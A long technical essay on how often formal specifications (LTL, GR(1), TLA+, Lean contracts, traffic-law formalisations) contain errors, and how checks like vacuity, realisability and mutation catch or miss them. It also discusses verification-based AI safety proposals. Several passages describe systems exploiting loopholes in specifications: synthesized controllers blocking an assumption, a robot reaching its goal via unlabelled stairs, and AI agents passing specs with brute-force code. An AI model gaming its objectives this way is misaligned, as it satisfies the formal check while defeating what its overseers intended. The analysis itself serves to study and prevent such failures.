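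Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, wrote software to detect this flaw in GR(1), a part of LTL that allows fairly fast synthesis. They applied it to 79 specifications and concluded that the flaw is common. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, concluded that vacuity is also common in benchmarks from the literature. According to Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2018), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, synthesis tools often produce controllers that satisfy the formula by actively preventing an assumption from holding, which is not what the designer intended.

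"Common" does not give a rate, and even a percentage would need careful interpretation because it would count whole specifications. Each specification contains many assumptions and guarantees, and a single flaw anywhere makes the whole specification count as faulty. The specifications that Maoz and Ringert analysed also include revisions of the same file, which are likely to share flaws.

Who wrote the specifications matters even more. The SYNTECH15 collection consists of 78 specifications for six Lego robots. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis* (2017) reports that third-year computer science undergraduates wrote them in a project class. The students had to get a physical robot working, so SYNTECH15 is better evidence than an exam question, but it doesn't show what experienced engineers produce. The sample is also effectively smaller than 78, because there are about 13 specifications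 per robot.

Vacuity in these collections includes harmless cases too. A guarantee that two others already imply is vacuous by Maoz and Shalom's kind of test, and deleting it does not change the permitted behaviour. They note that removing vacuous parts can make synthesis considerably faster. The flaw that lets a robot lean on the door is more serious, because it allows a controller to do nothing useful.

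Tool builders have responded in different ways. *Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language and editor that let the engineer request a strategy showing how the system could force its environment to break an assumption. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert leave the specification unchanged and modify the synthesis so that the controller never prevents the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when it could. This would stop the delivery robot from blocking the door, but the flaw would remain in the specification, and a controller synthesized by another tool could exploit it.

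In September 2026, *Realizability Is Not Enough* applied Maoz and Ringert's test to automatically built robot supervisors. Its software replaces the system's goals with an impossible one and checks whether the system can still win, which it can do only by breaking the assumptions. If the system can win, the software identifies the assumptions responsible, but it builds the supervisor whatever the result. This is reasonable for research, where refusing to build after a warning would stop many experiments. In a working project, the warning helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

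### Why the counts are lower bounds

Suppose a tool gives W warnings, a share p of them point to real errors, and the tool can detect a share d of all the errors in the specification. Then

total errors = p × W / d.

For the A-7 condition tables, W is 19 and p is 17/19, so the tool found 17 real errors. The total is therefore at least 17, and it would be 34 if the tool detected half of the errors. Nobody knows d, the fraction it detected, because measuring it requires a complete list of the errors, which spreadsheet experimenters had and Heitmeyer's team did not.

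For a whole specification, d is almost certainly well below 1. A row can cover every case without overlap and still specify the wrong mode for the aircraft in each one. Ehlers and Raman say that their checks, which are more varied than Heitmeyer's, cannot detect an engineer's mistaken idea of what the system is for. Fonseca's team searched more widely, since people read and questioned the specifications, but they also say they can't tell how many bugs they missed.

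The bound holds only for confirmed errors, so IBM's 20% and the synthesis results on vacuity, which count warnings, do not strictly qualify. It also applies only to the document examined. Researchers choose their case studies and are more likely to publish when a tool finds something, so the A-7's 17% could be a lower bound for that document and still be too high for a typical one. The bound also describes the specification before anyone acts on the warnings. Once the engineers have corrected what the tool found, p × W × (1/d − 1) errors remain, which could be any number from zero upwards. A specification with many reported defects may therefore end up with fewer errors than one nobody checked.

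### Reusable patterns

Engineers rarely write temporal formulas from scratch. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a survey of specifications from many sources and found that most fit a few patterns. One is "response", in which every event of one kind is later followed by an event of another kind. Others are "absence", meaning something never happens, and "existence", meaning it happens at least once. Each pattern has a scope, such as the whole trace or only the part before some event. An engineer can pick a pattern and a scope, fill in the propositions and copy a formula that experts have already checked.

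Using templates should remove a large share of the errors in the writing experiments. For example, "Whenever red is on, blue will be on then or later" is a response pattern, and people left out its G, but the template G(p → F q) already includes it. The survey therefore gives good reason to expect lower error rates in practice than in a class that wrote every formula by hand for sentences chosen for their difficulty.

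The survey still covers only the form of specifications, not whether they are correct. A formula can fit a pattern and be wrong for the job. The robot's mistaken formula from the first section, ¬hazard U goal, combines "existence" of the goal with "absence" of hazards before the goal. The correct formula differs only in applying "absence" to the whole trace. An engineer choosing from a menu of patterns could make the same error by picking the wrong scope, and the formula would look standard to a reviewer. Templates also don't prevent errors in the labels that go into them or in how requirements interact. For example, the delivery robot's assumptions can consist of two correct templates and still allow it to lean on the door.

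The study of Hoxha and colleagues' graphical tool comes closest to a measurement. Industry users in that study still got some formulas wrong, even with prepared forms to fill in. They were new to the tool, and an experienced team with a good library of patterns should do better. That team's remaining errors would mostly be wrong choices of pattern, scope or proposition, which consistency checks are not well suited to finding.

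## How length and density change the rate

A ten-line specification is not necessarily safer than a spreadsheet of two thousand cells, even though its author has fewer entries to write. A line of the specification is probably harder to get right than a cell, and the ten lines probably don't contain everything that could be wrong.

### Compounding

Suppose each of n elements has a probability p of being wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that an error in one element makes an error in another no more and no less likely. All n elements are then right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is

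1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of fifty cells has a 2% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Like most of the figures below, this one illustrates the arithmetic and is not a measurement. At an error rate of 5% per formula, the chance is about 40% for ten formulas and over 99% for a hundred. People tend to guess much lower. Panko writes that, given that 5% rate, many people expect only a 15% or 20% chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet.

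Panko's text wrongly gives the probability of an error as C^N, where C is the error rate and N is the number of formulas. For a 2% error rate and fifty formulas, that is practically zero. The table beside it has the right values, which equal 1 − (1 − C)^N, where 1 − C is the accuracy. Panko counts only root formulas, the ones a person composed, because copying a formula down a column repeats any error in it but adds no new chance of making one.

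### The choice of element

With a 2% error rate per cell, as in spreadsheets, the chance that a specification contains an error depends on what counts as a cell. For ten formulas of five symbols each, the chance is 18% if each formula counts as a cell (ten cells) and 64% if each symbol does (fifty cells).

Both figures are low beside the experiments, in which researchers got 28% of their LTL formulas wrong. For a formula of five symbols, the equivalent rate per symbol is the q for which 1 − (1 − q)^5 = 0.28, so

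q = 1 − 0.72^(1/5) ≈ 6.4%.

The table applies several rates to the same ten formulas. All the rows are illustrations and assume independence.

| Assumed error rate | Elements | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% per formula | 10 | 18% |
| 4.7% per formula | 10 | 38% |
| 2% per symbol | 50 | 64% |
| 6.4% per symbol | 50 | 96% |
| 28% per formula | 10 | 96% |

The last two rows agree because the 6.4% is the 28% converted to another unit, which adds no information. Applying a rate to another unit without converting it can mislead, as when someone applies 2% per cell to ten formulas and concludes that the specification is probably fine.

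The error rate per formula matters more than a modest difference in length. At 28% per formula, halving the specification from ten formulas to five lowers the chance of at least one error only from 96% to 81%, and three formulas are about as likely to contain an error as fifty spreadsheet cells at 2% per cell. At 4.7% per formula, near the top of the familiar range, ten formulas are more likely than not to be error-free.

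Five symbols is at the low end for the formulas in the experiments. The correct answers to Greenman and colleagues' five writing questions have 5 to 10 symbols, not counting brackets, with an average of 7.8. About five of those are operators and the rest are propositions such as "red", so 6.4% is roughly a rate per operator. For a five-symbol formula, the confidence interval around the 28% gives a range of 3.9% to 9.7% per symbol. Counting every symbol lowers the 6.4% to about 4.1%, which is within the 1% to 5% range for spreadsheets and code. On this evidence, people may be no more likely to make an error in an LTL symbol than in a spreadsheet cell.

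Still, a rate per symbol is rather artificial, because LTL errors aren't always single wrong symbols. A missing G is an absent symbol, and in the common mistake about "exactly one state" the whole structure was wrong. The whole formula is probably the better element to count for LTL, but its error rate isn't directly comparable with a rate per spreadsheet cell.

The number of rules also depends on the notation. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), a paper on an expert system for Danish traffic law, expresses one section of the law as a single rule, which software expands into six rules in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. If each rule has a 2% chance of containing an error, the section has a 2% chance when counted as one rule and an 11% chance when counted as six. The lower figure is more sensible because a person writes only one rule, and the software copies any mistake in it into the expanded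 rules.

### Errors that come in groups

The calculation's weakest assumption is that errors are independent, because a writer who misunderstands an operator is likely to misuse it repeatedly. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to explain formulas in English, half of the 57 students in one round and nine of the eleven in another treated "p until q" as if q might never happen. Someone who believes this risks making an error in every formula that contains the until operator, U.

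For a given average rate, this kind of clustering lowers the chance that a specification contains an error. If half of all authors get 50% of their formulas wrong and the other half get 6% wrong, the average is still 28%, but the chance that ten formulas by one author contain an error is 73% instead of 96%. In the extreme case, where 28% of authors get everything wrong and the others get everything right, the chance is 28% however long the specification is.

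If each of n formulas has probability p of being wrong, the expected number of wrong formulas is n × p, whether or not the errors are independent. Ten formulas with a 28% error rate therefore contain 2.8 wrong formulas on average. When errors cluster, more specifications have no errors, but the rest have more errors each. The expected number of errors is therefore safer to use than the probability of at least one error when comparing specifications of different lengths.

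Some errors arise only from a combination of elements. The delivery robot's specification contained two assumptions that were each acceptable but together let the robot satisfy it by leaning on a door. Ten formulas contain 45 pairs and a hundred contain 4,950, so the opportunities for this kind of error grow much faster than the specification. Shortening a specification therefore helps, and the compounding formula understates the benefit because it ignores combinations.

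### What one operator governs

The appendix of *Little Tricky Logic* defines the meaning of an LTL formula as a set of traces. Changing one symbol in the formula can change that set greatly. If a robot runs for ten states and "hazard" is either true or false in each, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible traces.

| Formula | Traces it accepts, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| G ¬hazard | 1 |
| ¬hazard | 512 |
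| F ¬hazard | 1,023 |
| G hazard | 1 |

The first formula, the intended one, accepts only the trace without hazards. Deleting G admits another 511 traces. Replacing G with F admits every trace except the one in which the robot is in a hazard in all ten states. Deleting ¬ makes the formula accept only that trace. The number of unwanted traces also grows with the number of states. Over twenty states, deleting G would admit more than half a million.

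A wrong spreadsheet cell usually changes one number and whatever depends on it. Some errors spread further, and a wrong interest rate can spoil an entire forecast, but many cells in a large spreadsheet affect little else. In a five-symbol formula, an error in almost any symbol can spoil the whole formula.

This makes each error more serious, but it is less clear that it makes them more frequent. Using an operator that covers every future state presumably takes more thought than adding up a column, and the measured rates per symbol are compatible with a moderate increase. Some slips are also harmless. Greenman and colleagues point out that (x U y) ∧ F y means the same as x U y. A person who adds F y may misunderstand "until", but the formula is still correct.

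A drastic change of meaning should also be easier to catch. Without its G, the hazard formula accepts half of all ten-state traces, so a person who checked a few random traces would soon find a bad one that it accepts. But engineers more often look at traces from a working system, and a robot that generally behaves well will rarely produce a bad trace.

Packing more into each formula is a poor way to shorten a specification. According to Panko, long spreadsheet formulas are more likely to be wrong than short ones, and people in an inspection experiment found fewer of the errors in them. He notes that John Raffensperger recommended longer formulas because a chain of short ones makes the reader follow links between distant cells. Panko thinks the evidence favours short formulas but says the question still needs direct research. A specification with two formulas of twenty-five symbols each may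 therefore be worse than one with ten formulas of five, although both have fifty symbols.

### How long specifications are

The formulas in reinforcement learning are usually very short. The goal-and-hazard formula has six symbols. The formula for Guo and colleagues' patrol task, in which agents must keep visiting two regions forever and avoid two others, has thirteen. Requirements for vehicles can be even shorter. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples such as "always stay in lane", which takes two symbols in LTL if "in lane" is a proposition.

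Specifications grow when they have to describe everything a system does. One of the best-known pieces of verified software is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and that the original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. That proof took 200,000 lines, and by 2015 the proof files totaled about 500,000.

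The central theorem fits on one line and states that the program refines the abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the program can do. But the abstract specification had 4,900 lines in 2009, about a third of the roughly 15,000 that the C program took in the same notation. At an error rate of 2% per line, the specification would have contained 98 faulty lines before checking.

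The project's records suggest that 2% is roughly right. The first stage of the proof compared the abstract specification with a more detailed, executable one and led to about 300 changes in the abstract version. About half of all the changes at that stage fixed bugs in the design or the algorithms, and the rest made verification more convenient. If the same split applies to the abstract specification alone, it received about 150 bug fixes, or 3 per 100 lines. A later stage found 144 defects in the C code, roughly 2 per 100 lines. The comparison is crude, since one change can affect several lines and the kernel had been in use before the later stage. Still, it gives little reason to think that specifications contain fewer errors per line than code.

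The seL4 project warns in its explanation for technical readers that the proof could not settle whether the specification described what people wanted. The team partly addressed this by proving shorter properties of the specification, including confidentiality, which means that nobody can read data without permission. The English statement is easy to audit, but the formal version excludes timing channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from how long operations take. Readers have to check the definitions to find this exclusion.

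Bormer, Blasum and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, note that tools can now handle large systems but full verification is still rare, and not only because large systems take more effort to verify. In their subtitle, they call specification "the New Bottleneck".

### Six hundred terms behind 111 traffic rules

Specifications of traffic rules fall between those of a robot's errand and those of an operating system kernel in size. The rules are short sentences in ordinary language that a self-driving car has to obey. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates codification, which turns a rule into a logical formula, from concretisation, which defines the formula's predicates precisely. A count of the formula's symbols measures the codification but leaves out the definitions of the predicates.

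Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise the German traffic rules that matter on motorways. Their report appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023). They needed more than 600 terms to formalise 111 rules. They assumed that a car's sensors could recognise about half of the terms directly, and tried to define the other half.

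One rule requires a driver to keep, in general, enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. In slightly simplified notation, the formula says that for any two vehicles a and b,

preceding(a, b) ∧ generally(a, b) → enough_distance(a, b).

The rule is harder to check than it looks. "Enough distance" depends on the stopping distance, which depends on speed, reaction time and braking distance. The shortest possible stopping distance also depends on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature, and the team could define it only in part. "Generally" covers exceptions such as driving in a convoy or moving off in a queue, which nobody can list completely.

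The team handled such vagueness by writing two versions of each rule, one that safely confirms compliance and one that safely confirms a violation. In their example, the compliance version applies to every pair of vehicles outside a convoy, while the violation version also requires a speed above 10 metres per second. Two cars driving too close together at 5 metres per second satisfy neither version, so the system returns no verdict. This sensibly avoids false certainty, but it turns 111 rules into 222 formulas.

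Fewer than 60 terms, under 10% of the total, lacked a complete definition. But only 62% of the 111 rules were completely formalised, because one incomplete term leaves every rule that uses it incomplete. If 10% of terms are incomplete and each rule uses four or five terms, then by the compounding formula between 34% and 41% of the rules would be incomplete.

Wrong definitions would spread in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of formulas and 1% of definitions are wrong. If a reviewer read only one formula for each of 111 rules, those formulas would contain about one error, and the definitions of their terms would contain about six more.

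### Whether a short specification is easier to audit

Some researchers want to base AI safety on specifications that outsiders can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

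They argue that regulators and the public could examine and challenge such a specification, which they cannot do with an opaque training process. Countries or companies that distrust each other could agree on a specification and check the resulting proofs. Developers could also reuse it, so verifying each new system would take less work. Nobody would have to understand the AI system or the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof.

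Those few hundred lines are the proof checker, not the specification. As with Lean's kernel, people still have to judge whether the proof establishes the right thing.

The better argument for short specifications is that engineers can write them for a whole system rather than for each part. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Sanjit Seshia and others, who advocate specifying safety at that level even if the parts are hard to specify. Engineers can state that a car must not collide with anyone, although they cannot formally state what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Some useful tasks also don't need an elaborate specification, such as building a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

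One objection is that a short formula only moves the content into its definitions and the world model. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice has the specification G ¬harmful, which is three symbols long. Auditing those symbols alone would be quick but would reveal almost nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust version would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends in complicated ways on facts about the world. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

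One design they consider has a logical formula at the top and uses neural networks to recognise the human concepts in it. An auditor could read the formula but not the networks. They rank this design below specifications in which people have audited every part, which seems right, but the ranking also shows that a readable top-level formula is not enough.

They reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that an AI system could carry out dangerous plans reliably only in a fairly predictable world, so an accurate model should be possible. Every approach to safety also makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. These replies give good reasons to think that an adequate model could exist, but weaker reasons to think that people could audit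 it, since an accurate model can still be too large or obscure to check.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest describing the range of things people might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, a model for a robot arm might allow a nearby person to move in any direction at up to two metres per second. That assumption is short and easy to dispute, but it makes the robot slow down for movements that people almost never make.

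The compounding formula also appears in one of their footnotes. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. The steps need not be independent if ε bounds the chance that the model is wrong at a step given that it was right at every earlier one. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

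Here n counts steps in time, so shortening the formula does not reduce it. An "always" that covers a thousand steps depends on the model being right at every step. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps n small.

So the relevant length is the length of everything a reader must accept to know what the formula requires. For the login example that could be quite short, because "credentials" and "log in" already have exact meanings inside a computer. For motorway driving it includes at least 600 terms, and for harmful advice nobody knows how long it is. Auditors can inspect a specification in a way they cannot inspect a neural network, as proponents say, but the number of symbols in the formula is a poor measure of how much work the inspection takes.

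Reuse could reduce that work considerably. If many specifications share a library of definitions, much as mathematicians share Mathlib, auditors need to check each definition only once, but the specifications would also share any errors that remain. Westhofen and colleagues describe an engineer who trains a car's sensors on a narrower class of vehicles than the lawyers had in mind, so the car misbehaves near rail vehicles. Such a mistake would affect every rule that mentions vehicles, however carefully people had read the rules.

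## Errors of intent and the missing test oracle

An auditor who has read a formula and every definition behind it still has to judge whether it describes what people want. A program's specification can serve as the oracle for testing it. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) recommends writing specifications so that software can record what a program did and compute whether the specification allows it. Testing the specification itself would require a trace, a check of whether the formula allows that trace, and an independent judgment of whether the trace is acceptable. *Intent Formalization* argues that only the user can supply that judgment.

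Let P be the set of traces a system can produce, S the set its formula accepts, and W the set people would accept. Verification proves that P lies inside S, but people want P to lie inside W. Verification guarantees this only if S also lies inside W. Nobody has a list of the traces in W. If the robot touches its dock and later runs out of battery in a corridor, its trace is in S but not in W.

### What the laboratory rates leave out

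The spreadsheet and LTL experiments avoided this difficulty by giving participants a requirement that counted as correct. The researchers could not have marked the answers if participants had also decided what the spreadsheet or formula was for.

If a formula has a translation error with probability t and an intent error with probability i, and the two are independent, the chance that something is wrong is

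1 − (1 − t)(1 − i).

With t at 20% and i at 10%, that is 28%. The experiments give estimates of t but none of i.

Some evidence about intent errors comes from spacecraft software. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes, including 87 in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The study is usually cited for finding that such errors arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

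Those 209 errors suggest that intent errors are a large share of the dangerous ones. That share may be inflated, because earlier checks had presumably removed many coding slips before the engineers tested the whole system. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of requirements that were right.

Testing does not find all missing requirements. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski report that spacecraft teams keep discovering requirements during deployment and afterward. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they examined seven spacecraft whose requirements changed after something unexpected happened in flight. The existing requirements were rarely incorrect, and engineers mostly added new ones to handle rare events or compensate for failed hardware. Some of these additions do not reflect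 a mistake, since nobody can foresee every hardware failure. But the typical gap was a requirement nobody had stated, like the one that the robot stay at its dock, and a count of incorrect requirements would miss it.

The closest figure we have to an error rate comes from mathematics, where 7 of the 50 *Annals* theorems (14%) lacked a necessary assumption. Mathematicians had written these theorems for publication and referees had read them, so 14% is not obviously too high an estimate for a safety requirement that someone drafted after a meeting.

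A requirement can also be too ambiguous to show what its author wanted. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined datasets of English sentences paired with temporal formulas. In one sentence, a robot must go first to A, then to B and stay there. Suppose the robot passes through B, visits A, and returns to B for good. Whether it has obeyed depends on whether "first" rules out any earlier visit to B or only requires a visit to A before the final stay at B.

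The datasets consistently use the lenient reading. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict one, because someone who writes "first" presumably means something by it. In two of the datasets, the two readings gave different formulas for 60 sentences, or 31%. For these sentences, a formula that is correct under one reading is a translation error under the other, and only the person who gave the instruction can say which reading they meant.

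### Propositions that are true in the wrong states

A formula with the right structure still fails if its labelling function marks a proposition true in the wrong states. The effect depends on whether the function marks too many states or too few, and on whether the formula requires or forbids the proposition.

| Formula | Labelling function marks too many states | Labelling function marks too few states |
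|---|---|---|
| F goal | Too weak: the robot can stop at something that is not the goal | Too strong: the robot arrives but the formula stays false |
| G ¬hazard | Too strong: the robot has to avoid safe ground | Too weak: the robot can enter hazards that have no label |

False alarms are hard to overlook. If a function wrongly reports a hazard in one safe state out of 1,000, and these mistakes are independent, the formula G ¬hazard is false on 63% of safe runs that last 1,000 states. But a function that never recognises an open stairwell raises no alarm about it, so the formula is true on every run in which the robot's only accident is falling down the stairs. The robot's measured success rate may even rise, because the stairs are a shorter route to the goal.

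There seems to be no published count of how often labelling functions contain either mistake, but there is some indirect evidence from other definitions. One bad definition can ruin many otherwise sound specifications. Of the 38 defective Lean specifications described below, 18 were defective because someone had mistranslated a definition or its meaning, and 16 of those 18 were in a single repository.

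Sometimes the right proposition does not exist. Saha and colleagues applied their software to 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, with a vocabulary of 352 propositions that a language model had drawn up from the law. One section describes aggressive driving through a series of offences, including speeding and following too closely. The software turned it into

G ¬aggressive_driving.

As with the chatbot's G ¬harmful, almost all the content is in the definition of the proposition, and somebody still has to write that definition. Saha and colleagues say missing propositions were the main limitation when formalising these laws.

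### Loud and silent errors

Some errors are obvious as soon as people use the specification. If a formula gives the robot five steps to reach a goal that is eight steps away, no plan satisfies it, and the planning software reports failure. Others go unnoticed. If the author forgets the clause about hazards, the software returns a plan immediately and nothing looks wrong.

Formulas that are too strong tend to cause visible problems, while formulas that are too weak tend to go unnoticed. A formula that is only slightly too strong may also go unnoticed, because it may just make the robot take a longer route. Common checks are also better at catching formulas that are too strong. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) checks contracts for existing code in two ways. One looks for anything the code does that contradicts the contract, and the other looks for recorded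 test behaviour that the contract excludes. Both find contracts that forbid too much, but a contract that permitted everything would pass both.

The table sorts the mistakes from the writing experiments in this way.

| Intended formula | What people wrote | Effect | Would ordinary use reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(red → F blue) | red → F blue | Too weak | No |
| ¬red U (red ∧ XG ¬red) | F(red ∧ XG ¬red) | Too weak | No |
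| F[0,30] G[0,20](v > 100) | F[0,30]((v > 100) → G[0,20](v > 100)) | Always true | No |
| F red | red | Too strong | Yes, if red starts off |
| red → blue | red ∧ blue | Too strong | Yes, if red starts off |
| red ∧ X blue | red ∧ blue | Accepts some wrong traces and rejects some right ones | Yes, if the lights are never on together |
| G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ XX red) | G ¬XXX red | Accepts some wrong traces and rejects some right ones | Yes, if red ever comes on after the third state |

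The most common mistake, leaving out the G at the front of a formula, is silent because it can only make the formula accept more traces. Forgetting a whole requirement has the same effect, because a specification that joins its requirements with "and" gets weaker when one is left out.

An omission from an assumption has the opposite effect. Suppose a delivery robot cannot control a door, and its specification is GF open → GF delivered. If the author drops the first G, the robot must keep delivering forever even if the door opens only once. No controller can do that if the door then jams shut, so a synthesis tool reports that the specification is impossible to meet, which exposes the same mistake that went unnoticed before.

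Because people fix the errors they notice, most surviving errors are silent. Suppose half of a team's errors are loud and half are silent, and ordinary use exposes 90% of the loud ones but only 10% of the silent ones. Once the team fixes those, 90% of the remaining errors are silent. Most of the surviving errors in miniF2F made problems too easy, which fits this pattern.

### Checks on a single specification

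Without an oracle, engineers have to rely on checks that don't require knowledge of what the author wanted. Vacuity checks are valuable because they can detect weak formulas, though only in extreme cases, where a formula or part of it has no effect. In first runs at IBM, they flagged about a fifth of formulas.

A realisability check finds out whether any controller could satisfy the specification whatever its environment does. Take a server with two rules:

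G(request → X grant) ∧ G(maintenance → ¬grant).

Some traces satisfy both rules, such as any trace without requests or maintenance. But if the environment sends a request and then starts maintenance in the next state, the server must both grant the request and refuse it. No controller can guarantee the specification, and the check detects this. Deleting either rule would make the specification realisable. More generally, weakening a specification never makes it unrealisable, so this check cannot reveal a missing requirement.

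*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model checker had checked in the specifications that passed. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each drafted 100 TLA+ specifications from English descriptions, and 30 of the 300 drafts passed. In nine of the 30, the system never left its initial state, although every reference system did. In another nine, the model checker checked only a basic condition on the form of the data, such as that a counter is a number. The remaining 12 described a system that changes, and the model checker checked a property of its behaviour.

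Mutation is a more demanding test, in which engineers usually break a system on purpose and check whether it then fails the specification. For example, someone could change the robot's model so that the robot takes a new route through a hazard. If G ¬hazard still passes, either the formula or its labelling function is faulty.

Bisharat and colleagues substituted the constant TRUE for each safety property the model checker had tested, then ran the checker again. They counted the original pass as meaningful only if the new run failed, which happened in 5 of the 18 cases they could test. Another 12 passes involved temporal properties, to which the test does not apply. They present the resulting rate, 5 of 300 drafts (1.7%), as a conservative lower bound.

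As described, this test does not measure whether a property is meaningful. TRUE holds in every reachable state of any system, so the second run should succeed however useful the property was. It can fail only if the specification also uses the property elsewhere, for example in the rule for the system's next step. A good property such as "two processes never write to the file at once" would therefore normally count as vacuous. The 12 drafts that passed the simpler screen are better evidence of how many were useful.

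*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports a more convincing mutation test, which compares a specification with 101 recorded stretches of a real system's behaviour. The hand-written reference specification matched all 101. When the researchers deleted either of two rules, exactly the three stretches they expected to fail did. The comparison could therefore detect a missing rule, at least where the recordings exercised it. It worked because the system already existed and the researchers took its behaviour as correct. Someone who writes an objective for an agent that doesn't exist yet has no such recordings, and has to decide which broken versions of the agent would be unacceptable.

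### Proofs that a specification is wrong

Machine-checked proofs can sometimes show that a specification is faulty. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software repositories in Lean, with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications. AI agents normally have to write programs and prove that the programs meet the specifications. An agent may instead prove that the reference program violates a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications contradict one another.

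While building the benchmark, the team found 38 defective specifications in nine repositories through this audit. One contradiction concerned Base64, which encodes data as text and uses "=" as padding. One specification required the program to recognise "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character in a range that included "=". Manual review had missed this contradiction.

Some of the repairs needed checking too. Four specifications compared two counts of bits, and the comparison failed when a count was too large for the computer's number format. The team's first draft repair was also unsound, and a second AI auditor rejected it.

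The 38 defects are 1.4% of the 2,705 specifications, which is within the range for spreadsheets and code, but this figure is not an error rate. Several defects shared a cause, and the count leaves out repositories that the team audited but could not bring up to standard. Most importantly, the audit finds only specifications that are too strict, either because no program can meet them or because the reference program doesn't. Ye and colleagues say that the audit cannot ensure that the specifications are correct or complete in meaning.

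The number of defects that both auditors found can be used to estimate how many both missed, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, the estimated total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which is two more than the 38 they found between them. Language models probably overlook similar things, so the true total is likely higher. The estimate also covers only defects that an agent could prove.

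One of the same repositories contains an example of what that estimate leaves out, a program for the assignment problem, such as finding the cheapest way to give each worker a job. The reference program uses an efficient algorithm, but three of the four AI configurations wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and it satisfied all the specifications. With 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments to try, which would surely take longer than most users want to wait. The specifications did not include a speed requirement, and no proof can show that a requirement is missing.

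### Comparing several versions

Like the method from the LTL Tutor's developers, the software that Saha and colleagues built looks for traces on which candidate formulas disagree. It gets four candidates for each requirement from two models, each run at two settings. For every candidate it computes two sets of traces:

- traces that this candidate accepts and all the others reject;
- traces that this candidate rejects and at least one other accepts.

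Language-model judges read examples from both sets and decide whether the English requirement allows them. The software passes these decisions back to the models, which revise their formulas until the candidate formulas nearly agree.

On two benchmarks without ambiguous sentences, 96.4% and 100% of the final formulas were correct, a modest gain over the 93.4% and 97.4% the same models got with ordinary prompting. Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words each, are much harder. The four first drafts were equivalent for only 25% of the laws, compared with 87% on one of the benchmarks.

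No correct formulas exist for these laws, so Saha and colleagues checked the results with people. For each formula, the software produced one of the shortest traces that violates it, and human raters judged whether that trace broke the law. They judged that it did for 89 of the 106 formulas (84%). This test can show only that a formula is too strong. A formula that forbids one offence but omits four others will pass, because the trace it rejects is a real offence.

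Saha and colleagues' main example appears to contain this kind of silent error. The law tells drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle, stop, and stay there until it has passed. The formula requires that whenever such a vehicle approaches and no officer is directing traffic, the driver will eventually be stopped at the side of the road, and will then stay until the vehicle has passed. "Eventually", written as the operator F, sets no deadline. A driver who blocks an ambulance and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula, because the ambulance has already passed and the driver no longer has to stay. Saha and colleagues present this use of F as a strength because, they say, it captures the phrase "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit".

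Comparing candidates also fails when they all share an error, because they then agree on every trace. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because the models in their tests were much less likely to agree on a wrong formula than on a right one.

Other researchers try to make shared errors less likely. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) states the same task in two formal languages with deliberately different structures and checks whether the two versions agree. *claimcheck* (2026) uses English as the second version. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the original requirement, because it might otherwise repeat the requirement instead of describing what the specification says. Another model then compares the description with the requirement.

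Comparing a specification with a second one could be very effective if their errors were independent. If two people each get 20% of their formulas wrong, both will be wrong on only 4% of them, and the comparison will miss only the cases in which they make the same mistake. In temporal logic, however, people often make the same mistake. Both versions also start from the same requirement, so if it omits that the robot must stay at its dock after reaching it, two faithful formulas will both omit this and the comparison will not reveal it.

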